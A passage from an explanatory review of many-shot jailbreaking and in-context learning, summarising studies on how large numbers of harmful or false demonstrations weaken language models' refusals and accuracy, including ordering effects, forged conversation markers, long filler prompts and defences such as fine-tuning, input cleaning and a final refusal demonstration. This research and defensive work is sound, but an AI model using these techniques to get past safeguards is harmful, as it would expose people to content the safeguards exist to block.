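Here w is the weight on the hypothesis that the demonstrated task is the one in progress. P⁺ is the probability of such an answer if that hypothesis is true, and P⁻ is the probability if it is false. The starting weights of the two hypotheses are ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, and K scales how much each demonstration counts. The second equation is the earlier formula with α = 0, b = ln(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) and γ = K ln(P⁺/P⁻). But p(n) levels off at P⁺, which can be below 100%, whereas Bigelow and colleagues' curve always approaches 100%.

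A plain power law assumes nothing about hypotheses. It has the form −ln p = Cn^(−β) + L, with C, β and L fitted to the data. The right-hand side is infinite at n = 0, so the law can't describe a model given no demonstrations.

The numbers below, again invented, illustrate the differences. All three curves reach 50% at about 21 demonstrations. The two Bayesian curves start with the false answer at 1%, and the power law, with L = 0, matches the discounted curve at one demonstration.

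| Demonstrations | 1 | 5 | 21 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount (α = 0, γ ≈ 0.22) | 1.2% | 2.9% | 50% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Discounted (α = 0.5, γ = 1) | 2.7% | 8.6% | 50% | 97% | >99.9% |
| Power law (C ≈ 3.6, β ≈ 0.54) | 2.7% | 22% | 50% | 68% | 84% |

The power-law curve rises sooner than the undiscounted curve but later falls far behind it. Near the top of the undiscounted curve, a fixed number of extra demonstrations halves the remaining chance of the true answer. Under the power law, each halving requires about 3.6 times as many demonstrations in total. This difference matters more than the position of the crossover to an attacker who wants a false answer nearly always rather than half the time.

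Measurements have not settled which curve is right. Arora and colleagues first trained small models on an artificial language generated by five random processes, so that they knew the true starting weights. When they fitted the laws to the whole of a learning curve, every law had a typical error of 2.7% to 2.8% of the average probability. When they fitted only the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest, the error was 4.9% for the Bayesian law and 6.2% for the power law. A Bayesian version with more free parameters had an error of 18.2%, so the advantage depends on how tightly the law is constrained as well as on its Bayesian form.

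Arora and colleagues then studied seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The average errors ranged from 16.0% to 16.8%, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. They conclude that a Bayesian reading is compatible with how the models behave, but do not claim to have proved it.

Their law can be used to study what safety training changes. The chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe behaviour a lower starting weight than the untuned version did, but enough demonstrations still brought w close to 1. In the terms used above, training lowered b but did not stop evidence from accumulating, which fits the success of many-shot jailbreaks. This may not hold for all training. In the artificial-language models, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, also changed the probabilities P⁺, and every law fitted worse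 as that training went on.

### Belief or copying

The curve can rise without the model having anything like a belief about the prompt. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that much in-context learning comes from a copying circuit made of two kinds of attention head. One kind passes information about each word to the next position. The other, the induction head, finds earlier occurrences of the current word and raises the score of whatever followed them, so if B followed A earlier, the circuit predicts B when A appears again. More repetitions give the circuit more places to copy from, so accuracy rises with the length of the prompt.

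Literal copying could easily explain the effect of a repeated target claim. It explains the effect of the list of false capitals less well, because "Sydney" appears nowhere in the prompt. It also explains the persona results less well. "Yes" and "No" are each right half the time, so a model that copied the more frequent answer would match the persona in only about half the cases. A looser kind of copying, in which the model reuses the answer to the most similar earlier question, could do better.

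Researchers have debated this question using an artificial task. They arrange 16 unrelated words in a 4×4 grid and give Llama-3.1-8B a random walk over it, a long string in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. After about 1,000 words, the model puts roughly 90% of its probability on valid next words. Its internal representations of the 16 words also come to resemble the grid when projected onto two dimensions. The study that introduced the task took this resemblance as a sign that the model had inferred the grid.

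Arditi (2026) replied in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying is enough, because any word that followed "apple" once is a valid next step after "apple". Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 heads that most clearly attend to the previous word cut it to 0.30. Switching off 32 other heads at random left it at about 0.85. Arditi also took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours on the grid. That one step produced a grid-like picture without any inference. He acknowledges that this does not explain why the picture emerges so late in the walk, and that copying may not be enough for harder tasks.

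Kowalyshyn and colleagues then set two maps against each other. They alternated stretches of a walk on the grid with stretches of a walk on a 16-word ring, in varying proportions, and reported three results against pure copying:

- The model needed more text to commit to the grid than to the ring. In the formula this appears as a lower b for the grid, which has more links and takes more bits to describe.
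- When the two maps had equal shares of the text, both were visible in the model's representations, in separate directions.
- Transplanting the internal state at the last word of a grid prompt into a ring prompt carried over nearly all of the preference for the grid (98.7% at layer 30 of 32). It also favoured links that had never occurred in the ring prompt.

None of these results rules out copying. A given link recurs more often on a ring with 16 links than on a grid with 24, so a copying circuit would also have more repetitions to use on the ring. In one of the fits, the baseline for b reached the limit the researchers had set, which makes the estimated difference less reliable. A lower score on their measure of map-like structure means more structure, but the score rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the ring walk grew longer. The transplanted state came from a prompt that contained a long grid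 walk, so a copying circuit could have picked up the missing links there before the transplant.

A steering experiment gives stronger evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues averaged the difference between the model's states on grid and ring prompts, then added the resulting vector to its states on new ring prompts. This recovered 45% of the difference in preference between the two maps, while random vectors and vectors computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. So the model carries a general signal for which map is in use, and the signal affects its predictions. The same vector had little effect on predictions of individual links that the prompt had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about structure operate together.

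Other evidence also points to a mixture. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the strongest induction head significantly harmed copying in three small models but had weak or no significant effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage. Sahin, Feucht and Wendler (2025) also cite findings that induction heads work in parallel with other components.

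Repeating the exact target sentence should be the most effective attack if the model mainly copies, but if it weighs evidence, varied demonstrations should add more than identical ones because they are less redundant. Experiments with random walks over a grid of words cannot show which mechanism applies to false facts. An experiment could test this by comparing identical false statements with varied ones while keeping the number of statements fixed.

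## Do many demonstrations overcome a model's refusals?

Hundreds of harmful demonstrations overcame the refusals of several leading models of 2023. Results for newer models vary widely. One of Google's open models stopped refusing most harmful requests after a few dozen demonstrations, while one of OpenAI's open models hardly changed. All these attacks rely on showing the model a pattern, in this case an assistant behaving badly.

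### The experiments of 2024

During 2023, the longest prompts that models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text) to as many as 10 million. Anil and colleagues tested whether longer prompts made an old attack stronger, using up to 256 harmful demonstrations where earlier researchers had used a handful. They generated the demonstrations with a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, shuffled them, formatted them as a conversation and put the target request at the end.

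They tested three kinds of behaviour:

- help with harmful acts, such as making weapons or spreading disinformation
- yes/no answers that express a malign personality, such as psychopathy
- insults in reply to harmless questions

The attack never worked on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's model at the time, with five demonstrations, but it worked consistently with 256. The success rate for harmful requests was still rising at the longest prompts tested, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. With enough demonstrations, the model almost always gave the personality answers and the insults. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the malign personality. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these figures are not an estimate of today's risk.

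Part of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The attack succeeded against Claude 2.0 more often than any other attack in the benchmark did, sometimes by a wide margin.

An attacker may not have examples of the content they want, so Anil and colleagues also tested demonstrations on other topics. When the target requests concerned deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone failed, but demonstrations drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception. This fits the idea that a prompt is evidence about what kind of text the model is processing. Demonstrations about discrimination alone suggest only that the assistant answers discriminatory requests, while varied demonstrations suggest that it answers any request.

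### What safety training changed

The results followed the power law introduced earlier,

−ln p = Cn^(−β) + L,

where n is the number of demonstrations and p is the probability of a particular harmful reply. If L is zero, the law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. C sets the height of the line and β its slope, which is how quickly further demonstrations help the attacker. The number needed to reach a given p is then

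n = (C / −ln p)^(1/β).

Anil and colleagues measured the line repeatedly while they put models through ordinary safety training. The training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce good replies, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for them. Both raised C, so a harmful reply became less likely at any given number of demonstrations, but neither reduced β.

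Suppose, for illustration, that an attack needs 64 demonstrations and β is 0.5. If training doubles C, the attacker needs 256. If β were 0.25 and the attack still needed 64 demonstrations before training, the same doubling would raise the number to 1,024. At roughly 270 tokens per demonstration, that is about 280,000 tokens, which some models could already accept by the end of 2023. Lowering the slope, β, is far more effective. Halving it from 0.5 to 0.25 without changing C raises the requirement from 64 demonstrations to 4,096, and if β were zero, no number would be enough.

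Training aimed directly at the attack did no better. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to attacks with up to ten demonstrations, then tested it with up to 30. Again C rose and the slope hardly changed. They got the same result when they used reinforcement learning on such attacks with a smaller version of Claude 2.0. Arora and colleagues' later finding for Llama 3.1 8B agrees with these results.

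A long enough prompt may not always defeat safety training. If L is above zero, the probability of the harmful reply levels off at e^(−L), however long the prompt. The line also describes the probability of one particular harmful text, which can rise a lot while the model still refuses. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B's harmful replies became steadily more probable as they added demonstrations, but the attack success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range.

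Anil and colleagues' results on model size were also worrying at the time. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes on many tasks because they were better at learning from examples. The researchers found power laws of the same shape on ordinary question-answering tasks, and concluded that it might be hard to block the attack without damaging the models' ability to learn from examples. Later experiments suggest that training can matter more than model size.

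### Harmful and harmless demonstrations

A model that reads a hundred harmful exchanges could learn that this assistant helps with everything, or specifically that it helps with harmful requests. Prompts filled with harmful demonstrations can't tell these apart. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, therefore mixed them with benign demonstrations, in which the assistant helps with a harmless request. They compared three hypotheses:

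- **Total count.** Only the total number of demonstrations matters, because each one shows an assistant that complies.
- **Harmful count.** Only the harmful demonstrations matter. The model already helps with harmless requests, so seeing it do so is no news.
- **Joint count.** Both kinds matter. Benign demonstrations may add to the effect of harmful ones (amplification) or work against it (dilution), for example by reminding the model of its usual helpful and harmless character.

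Dai and Patel tested four open models: Llama-3.1-8B from Meta, OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI, Gemma-4-31B from Google and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI. They presented the demonstrations as earlier turns of the conversation, normally with benign ones first and harmful ones last, then added one of 1,404 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. They ran every request with two random selections of demonstrations, which gave 2,808 replies for each condition.

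In Dai and Patel's results, "compliance" means only that the model did not refuse. They used a classifier called WildGuard to detect refusals and counted every other reply as compliance, even if it was vague or useless. This helps explain why Llama-3.1-8B "complied" with 33.8% of the requests when the prompt contained no demonstrations. Another study of the same model used different requests and asked two language models whether each reply was appropriate. Without demonstrations, at most 8% of the model's replies to harmful requests failed that test. The changes in Dai and Patel's rates are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

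#### Which demonstrations count

Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance depends only on the number of demonstrations. To test this, Dai and Patel fixed that number at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 and varied the harmful share from none to all. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were statistically significant at every prompt length.

GPT-OSS-20B's compliance, by contrast, started at 10.3% and stayed low even with 128 demonstrations. Some differences between mixtures were statistically significant but small, and they disappeared at every length when the benign demonstrations were harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained the model specifically against many-shot attacks, but they have no direct evidence.

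They then held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. To summarise the results, they fitted

log-odds of compliance = a₀ + a₁ ln(H + 1) + a₂ ln(B + 1),

where H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B the number of benign ones. The coefficient a₂ decides between the remaining hypotheses. It should be about zero if only harmful demonstrations matter, positive for amplification and negative for dilution. The table also converts a₂ into the change in the odds of compliance when 31 benign demonstrations join a prompt that had none. Its last column gives the effect of order, which a separate experiment measured.

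| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | a₂ | Change in odds from 31 benign demonstrations | Gain from placing harmful demonstrations last instead of first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | −46% | about 19 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | −50% | 35 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% | about 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | +12% | no more than 2 points |

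Benign demonstrations roughly halved the odds of compliance in Llama and Gemma, made no detectable difference in OLMo, and raised the odds by 12% in GPT-OSS-20B. That increase is very small, since it would raise compliance from 10.3% to only about 11.4%.

Diluting harmful demonstrations with ordinary conversation can even make the attack less effective than sending the request alone. When 16 of 64 demonstrations were harmful, Llama's compliance was 10.5 percentage points lower than with no demonstrations. It was 7 points higher when half were harmful and 17 points higher when three-quarters were.

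The benign demonstrations in the main experiments were everyday requests unrelated to safety. Dai and Patel repeated the test with harmless requests that sound alarming, and with the rewrites, which had the same sentence structure as the harmful requests and a similar length. They found the same overall pattern, so the models were responding to whether the assistant had helped with something harmful, not to the topic or style of the exchange.

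#### Order

In the experiment on order, each prompt contained 64 demonstrations, half of them harmful. In the three models that responded to the attack, compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last. It was lower when the two kinds alternated or appeared in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Those last two placements gave nearly identical results, so compliance seems to depend on having harmful demonstrations close to the final request.

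Gemma was the most sensitive to order. With only 16 harmful demonstrations out of 64, it complied with 51.1% of requests if the harmful demonstrations came last, compared with 22% to 32% in the other orders. With 48 harmful demonstrations out of 64, alternating the two kinds worked slightly better than putting the harmful ones last (72.5% against 68.3%), presumably because some harmful demonstrations were near the end either way.

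The log-odds formula has no term for order, so with an effect this large it will be inaccurate for a mixed prompt. Recency doesn't explain the dilution, however, because the harmful demonstrations in those tests always came directly before the request, and the benign ones lowered compliance even though they came earlier.

#### Stages of training

OLMo's developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could check when the model's response to benign demonstrations developed. After supervised fine-tuning, a₂ was +0.092, meaning benign demonstrations made the model more likely to answer harmful requests. It was −0.011 after direct preference optimisation and −0.012 after a final stage of reinforcement learning, and neither value was distinguishable from zero. Reinforcement learning also lowered compliance overall.

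The fine-tuned model seems not to have fully separated being helpful from answering harmful requests, and training on preferences seems to have separated them. This training removed the effect of one kind of demonstration, whereas the training Anil and colleagues described only lowered every attack's initial chance of success. Harmful demonstrations still worked on the finished model, though, and the comparison covers a single model family. Dai and Patel leave open what changed inside the network.

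#### Copying the format but still refusing

Dai and Patel also started every demonstrated answer with the same short phrase and checked whether the models copied it. When the phrase was neutral, Llama used it in 86.9% of its refusals. Llama had copied the style of the demonstrations but not their compliance, which is the second outcome on the scale from correction to silent adoption. Gemma almost never used the phrase when it refused. When the phrase signalled willingness, Gemma used it in 52.1% of its compliant replies and 0.1% of its refusals.

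Dai and Patel infer that refusal in Gemma overrides everything the model has picked up from the prompt, whereas in Llama, whether the model refuses is separate from which format it uses. A test that measures imitation of the demonstrations would therefore rate Llama as highly vulnerable even on requests that it refuses.

### Larger models

Many-shot attacks also do poorly on newer models other than GPT-OSS-20B. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked several models before testing a defence. They counted an attack as successful only if Llama Guard 3, a classifier, judged the reply unsafe, which is a stricter standard than the model not refusing. On HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% against Qwen2.5-7B, but only 10.2% against GPT-4o and 10.5% against Gemini 2.5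 Pro. With 256 demonstrations, it succeeded 10.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3.

These four models are much larger than the two whose refusals were overcome, so greater size does not guarantee greater vulnerability. Anil and colleagues found steeper slopes in larger models, but they were comparing models with similar training. Differences in safety training between companies can outweigh the effect of size.

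Despite these low rates, the four models may still have been vulnerable to attacks that build up over a conversation. Crescendo, which moves gradually towards the harmful request over several turns, succeeded against GPT-4o in 46.0% of cases on HarmBench and 100% on AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests. A developer can apparently make a model resist long lists of harmful examples without protecting it from a more gradual approach. All these models now have successors, to which these figures do not apply.

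### The length of the prompt

Every added demonstration also makes the prompt longer, and length alone might weaken a model's refusals. Kim and colleagues tested this with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. They used 50 clearly harmful requests that models had refused under an ordinary instruction.

They first filled prompts of the same length with different numbers of harmful demonstrations. A 128,000-token prompt, the maximum length, held 128 long demonstrations, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Success rates followed prompt length much more closely than the number of demonstrations, and rose sharply near the maximum length.

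Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful demonstrations with other material. Harmless questions and answers worked as well or better on the Llama models, as did meaningless placeholder text on the Llama 3.1 models. Essays about unrelated subjects worked better than harmful demonstrations on several models. Repeating one harmless exchange hundreds of times also had a strong effect on the Llama models. Kim and colleagues conclude that length is the main factor and that content matters little. Varying the topics did not consistently help, contrary to Anil and colleagues' result. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference, since they used public datasets and Anil and colleagues generated new examples.

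However, all these prompts opened with an explicit instruction to disregard safety rules. When Kim and colleagues used an ordinary instruction instead, the models largely resisted, though attacks succeeded somewhat more often near the maximum length. Most of their comparisons therefore show that long filler makes a model more likely to obey an instruction to misbehave, not that filler can overcome refusals without one.

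This probably explains much of the conflict with Dai and Patel, who found that harmless demonstrations made the same Llama-3.1-8B less compliant. Their prompts contained no instruction to misbehave, so only the demonstrations pushed the model towards complying. They also varied the mix of harmful and harmless demonstrations while keeping the total number fixed. The result held when both kinds were of similar length, so length can't explain it. However, they cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters, so 128 of them come to perhaps half of Kim and colleagues' maximum prompt length.

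Safety training may also have made harmful demonstrations less effective than harmless ones. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. Harmful demonstrations were more effective than harmless ones in the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training, but less effective in the finished model. The finished model may have learned to treat a long list of harmful exchanges, but not harmless ones, as a warning sign. If so, a developer who tests only with harmful demonstrations could overestimate how well the training has worked.

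More demonstrations do not always help the attacker. Kim and colleagues found that success often peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and then recovered near the maximum length. *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reported an unexpected dip for Gemma 2B at 32 demonstrations.

### Training and input cleaning as defences

A developer can train the model to resist the attack or alter the prompt before the model reads it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) combined the two on Llama-3.1-8B in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, which included attacks followed by a proper refusal, ordinary conversations, and number puzzles that it could solve only by learning from the prompt.

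They altered the prompt by cleaning the input. A company that runs a model can delete the markers for user and assistant turns from anything a user submits, so an attacker who wants to forge a conversation has to invent substitutes. Half of the attacks in the training data used such substitutes.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested 100 attacks from each of four datasets, mostly with 48 demonstrations, and had two language models judge the replies. On the first set of harmful requests, the model gave inappropriate replies in 44% to 46% of cases before fine-tuning, depending on the judge, and in 2% afterwards. On the other two sets of harmful requests, the rate fell from 29% to 1% and from about 22% to 4%. Attacks meant to make the model insult the user succeeded in 96% to 97% of cases before fine-tuning and in 3% or less afterwards.

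Cleaning alone reduced the attack's success rate to 1% or less on all three sets of harmful requests. It worked much less well for insults, where the attack still succeeded in 54% to 73% of cases. This partly contradicts Anil and colleagues, who found that changing the labels on the turns did not stop the attack and may even have strengthened it. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model couldn't interpret the unfamiliar markers. A more capable model might be able to interpret them, so cleaning might protect it less.

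Unlike Anil and colleagues' training, their fine-tuning also flattened the slope of the power law, which they attribute to the substitute markers in the training data. The slope disappeared or changed sign on most of the datasets, but some of it remained on the first set of harmful requests. Extrapolating from that remaining slope, they estimated that attacks on the fine-tuned model would begin to work at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they took the model's limit to be 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran the same model, without the fine-tuning, on prompts of 128,000 tokens, so an attacker could go well beyond 32,000. The estimate is rough, and neither group tested the fine-tuned model at that length.

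To check whether the defence made the model refuse harmless requests, Ackerman and Panickssery tested it on 200 that sound dangerous. The fine-tuned model wrongly refused significantly fewer of them than the original. It also did as well as the original on a task that requires learning from examples, and its scores on a general conversation test did not change significantly. The one visible drawback was in style. In a side-by-side comparison on ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's reply in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%.

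### Safe demonstrations as a defence

A defender can put demonstrations of refusal at the start of the prompt to counter harmful demonstrations, but this does little. Anil and colleagues found that it lowered the success of a 205-demonstration attack from 61% to 54%. Chen and colleagues found a similar reduction on Llama-3.1-8B, from 63.5% to 55.0%, with ten examples. In Anil and colleagues' test, a written warning before and after the user's text cut success much further, from 61% to 2%, but they did not measure whether it made the model less useful.

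Safe demonstrations can weaken other protections. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined a few safe examples with two kinds of protective system prompt. Identity prompts tell the model that it is a safe assistant, and task prompts tell it to produce safe replies. Adding examples raised the share of safe replies by an average of 2.0 percentage points with identity prompts but lowered it by 6.6 with task prompts. The largest loss was 21.2 points. The six attacks tested used role-play and similar devices, so the results show side effects of adding examples but don't measure resistance to many-shot attacks.

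Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to diluted attention. A model divides a fixed amount of attention among everything in the prompt, so added examples leave less for the instruction. But dilution would also affect the identity prompt, which the examples helped. The difference must therefore be explained mainly by their other proposal, that safe examples reinforce the identity the prompt has set up, and the averages alone can't confirm that.

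Chen and colleagues instead put a single demonstration, a harmful request followed by a refusal, at the end of the prompt, after the user's request. They used the same demonstration in every conversation. On HarmBench, it reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o, and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Llama, the rate was still 58.0% when the demonstration was at the start of the prompt and 42.5% when it was in the middle. This matches the recency effect that Dai and Patel found for harmful demonstrations, and suggests that earlier defences of this kind failed mainly because the refusals were too far from the reply.

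The starting rates for the two small models are uncertain. Chen and colleagues present them as results for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere they report that Llama's rate peaked at 63.5% with 64 demonstrations and that Qwen's rose from 22.0% to 39.5% between 32 and 256. The defence's benefit at exactly 32 demonstrations may therefore be smaller than it looks. With the defence in place, the success rate stayed at about 4% or below in all four models, at every number of demonstrations tested.

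Their theory is less convincing than their results. They describe a many-shot attack as a temporary form of harmful fine-tuning. In their account, accumulating harmful demonstrations move the model's internal state at the target request away from the region associated with refusal, and one strong demonstration of refusal moves it back. They observed the drift away from refusal in two models with up to 16 demonstrations. But the refusal demonstration comes after the request, and these models process text from left to right, so it can't change the state already computed at the request. It must affect the reply in some other way, perhaps because it is the most recent text the model has processed.

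On two sets of harmless questions, the defence barely changed the rate of wrongful refusals in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, Qwen's rate doubled, but only from 1.6% to 3.2%. MUSE, a defence that retrains the model, raised the rate much more.

| Defence | Attack success before | After | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals placed first (Anil and colleagues) | 61% | 54% | Not reported |
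| Written warnings (Anil and colleagues) | 61% | 2% | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning, first set of harmful requests (Ackerman and Panickssery) | 44–46% | 2% | Fewer than before |
| Input cleaning, same requests (Ackerman and Panickssery) | 44–46% | 1% | Not reported |
| MUSE, on Llama-3.1-8B (Chen and colleagues) | 63.5% | 25.0% | 9.0% before, 28.0% after |
| One refusal placed last, on Llama-3.1-8B (Chen and colleagues) | 63.5% | 4.2% | 9.0% before, 9.2% after |

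The three studies used different models, requests and judges, so only rows from the same study can be compared. Chen and colleagues used existing attacks, which nobody had designed with the final refusal in mind. An attacker who knows that every prompt will end with the same refusal could try to make the model disregard it, which is easier when the text never changes.

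## Do many false demonstrations make a model state falsehoods?

A long list of false answers usually makes a model less accurate, but it does not reliably make the model state falsehoods. The effect seems strongest when the wrong answers follow a pattern that the model can reuse. There is less evidence about false demonstrations than about harmful ones. Most of it comes from small models that sorted texts into categories, and very little comes from factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is.

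### A thousand false sums

An early experiment tested this on GPT-4 with simple arithmetic. Each prompt listed between 0 and 1,024 false sums of single-digit numbers, such as "3+4=12" and "8+1=5", and ended with an unfinished sum for the model to complete. The experimenter ran 100 different prompts at each list length.

GPT-4's error rate never exceeded 38%. It rose as the lists grew from 0 to 32 sums, fell between 32 and 128, and rose again up to 1,024. The published summary also gives 128 as one of the two peaks, so the position of the first peak is uncertain. The experimenter was testing the fear that a small amount of bad text could cause lasting bad behaviour in a model, which did not happen with arithmetic.

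The result is hard to reconcile with the log-odds formula. Suppose one sum in a thousand is wrong in truthful text, and the model starts with odds of a million to one against a list in which every sum is wrong. Each false sum then multiplies the odds by 1,000, which adds 6.9 to log-odds that began at −13.8. An ideal reader would reach even chances after two false sums and odds of 1,000 to 1 after three. With a discount of α = 0.5, reaching even chances would take four. For every longer list, the formula predicts a probability close to 100%, and it never predicts that the probability will fall as the list grows.

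Arora and colleagues' version of the law lets the curve level off below 100%, but here that would mean the model had recognised a list of wrong sums and still predicted mostly right answers.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the wrong answers were random. The experimenter took each one from the sum of two other digits and drew again if it was correct. A model that detected this pattern still could not predict which wrong number came next. It would divide its probability among 16 numbers, and the most likely of them would get at most about 12%. If the model assigns 85% probability to the answers being random and 15% to their being ordinary arithmetic, the correct sum is still its single most likely answer, at 15%.

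The sampling setting therefore matters a great deal, but the published description does not give it. If GPT-4 always returned its most likely answer, it could have detected the pattern and still been right most of the time. If it sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, 38 wrong answers in 100 would mean that the correct sum still had more than half of the probability.

The dip between 32 and 128 sums is weak evidence against the formula, because each length had only 100 prompts. With so few, two rates in this range would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became unlikely as the cause. The experimenter had no explanation for the dip.

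In ten replies to short lists, GPT-4 began to comment on the list instead of completing the sum, for example by objecting that the sequence did not follow. Eight of these replies came after two false sums, one after a single false sum, and one after four. GPT-4 never commented on longer lists, so it had adopted the format of the task even though it mostly kept to correct arithmetic.

The experiment is weak evidence about current models, since it tested one model that its developer has long since replaced. It also counted any wrong number as a falsehood, whereas an attacker normally wants a particular false answer. If GPT-4 had spread its 38 wrong answers evenly over the 16 possible wrong sums, each sum would have appeared in about 2% of replies.

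### How GPT-J copied wrong labels

Halawi and colleagues used demonstrations whose wrong labels followed a fixed rule. They tested 11 models on 14 text datasets, including film reviews, news stories and hate speech. After 40 of these demonstrations, GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the rule's wrong label about twice as often as it had at the start.

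To find out where the error arose, Halawi and colleagues converted the model's intermediate state after each layer into an answer, as if the network had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false demonstrations. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct demonstrations and fell with false ones. The researchers call this fall "overthinking" because the model would have been more accurate if it had stopped earlier.

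Switching off every layer after the sixteenth raised GPT-J's accuracy with false labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it by only 1.5 points with correct labels. Switching off just the attention heads in those layers worked equally well, while switching off just the MLPs made almost no difference, so the attention heads caused most of the later layers' harm. The gain was only 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and less than one point in GPT-NeoX.

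Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copied false labels. In a toy task, the prompt labelled vegetables as "sport", and the last item was "beet". Some heads, which they named false induction heads, attended to the word "sport" after tomato, garlic and kale, and raised its score as the answer for beet. The five clearest examples in GPT-J raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the correct label's. For randomly chosen heads, there was almost no difference.

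Removing those five heads, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations, and barely affected accuracy with correct ones. Removing five random heads hardly helped. The researchers had picked the heads using only the toy task, so the same heads have a similar effect across many tasks. But more than 60% of the gap remained, either because other parts of the network also copy labels or because setting a head's output to zero itself harms performance. When only half of the labels were wrong, removing the heads closed about 15% of the gap.

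This looser kind of copying still requires the answer to be in the prompt, as every label is in a classification task. So these heads could not supply "Sydney" after a list of false capitals, though they might help the model recognise what the listed answers have in common.

The work is now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 or earlier and most had no training in conversation. Its lasting contribution is evidence that a model can have the right answer through half its layers and still give the wrong one. This effect depended on the meaning of the labels. When the researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in one task, stopping at an early layer was no longer more accurate than guessing.

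### Flipped labels

Later experiments have mostly used the same method under the name "flipped labels". The prompt labels praise as negative and criticism as positive, and the model then has to label a new text. If it answers "negative" to a glowing review, the answer is false by the ordinary meaning of the word, but the model may have learned from the prompt that "negative" means praise here. A flipped label is therefore weaker evidence of a successful attack than naming the wrong capital for a country.

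Krishna Kumar (2025) concluded in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* that small models cannot learn flipped labels from a few demonstrations. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, using at most eight demonstrations. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero across thousands of answers.

The rate had to be zero, because the paper defines it as the share of answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. If the true label is "positive", the flipped label is "negative", and no answer can match both. The same is true of the tasks with three labels, because each label becomes a different one. Even a model that flipped every label would score zero.

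The study's other figures are more informative. The table shows them for the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. The last column covers outputs that match neither the true nor the flipped label.

| Task | Possible labels | True label, no demonstrations | True label, eight flipped demonstrations | Flipped label | Any other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 90.4% | 47.4% | 52.6% | – |
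| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 92.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |
| Hate speech (ETHOS) | 2 | 66.4% | 53.7% | 46.3% | – |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 2 | 69.2% | 44.7% | 55.3% | – |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 2 | 40.6% | 71.6% | 28.4% | – |
| Logical inference (MNLI) | 3 | 60.9% | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| Logical inference (SNLI) | 3 | 60.2% | 53.9% | 23.8% | 22.3% |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 76.0% | 43.9% | 20.8% | 35.3% |

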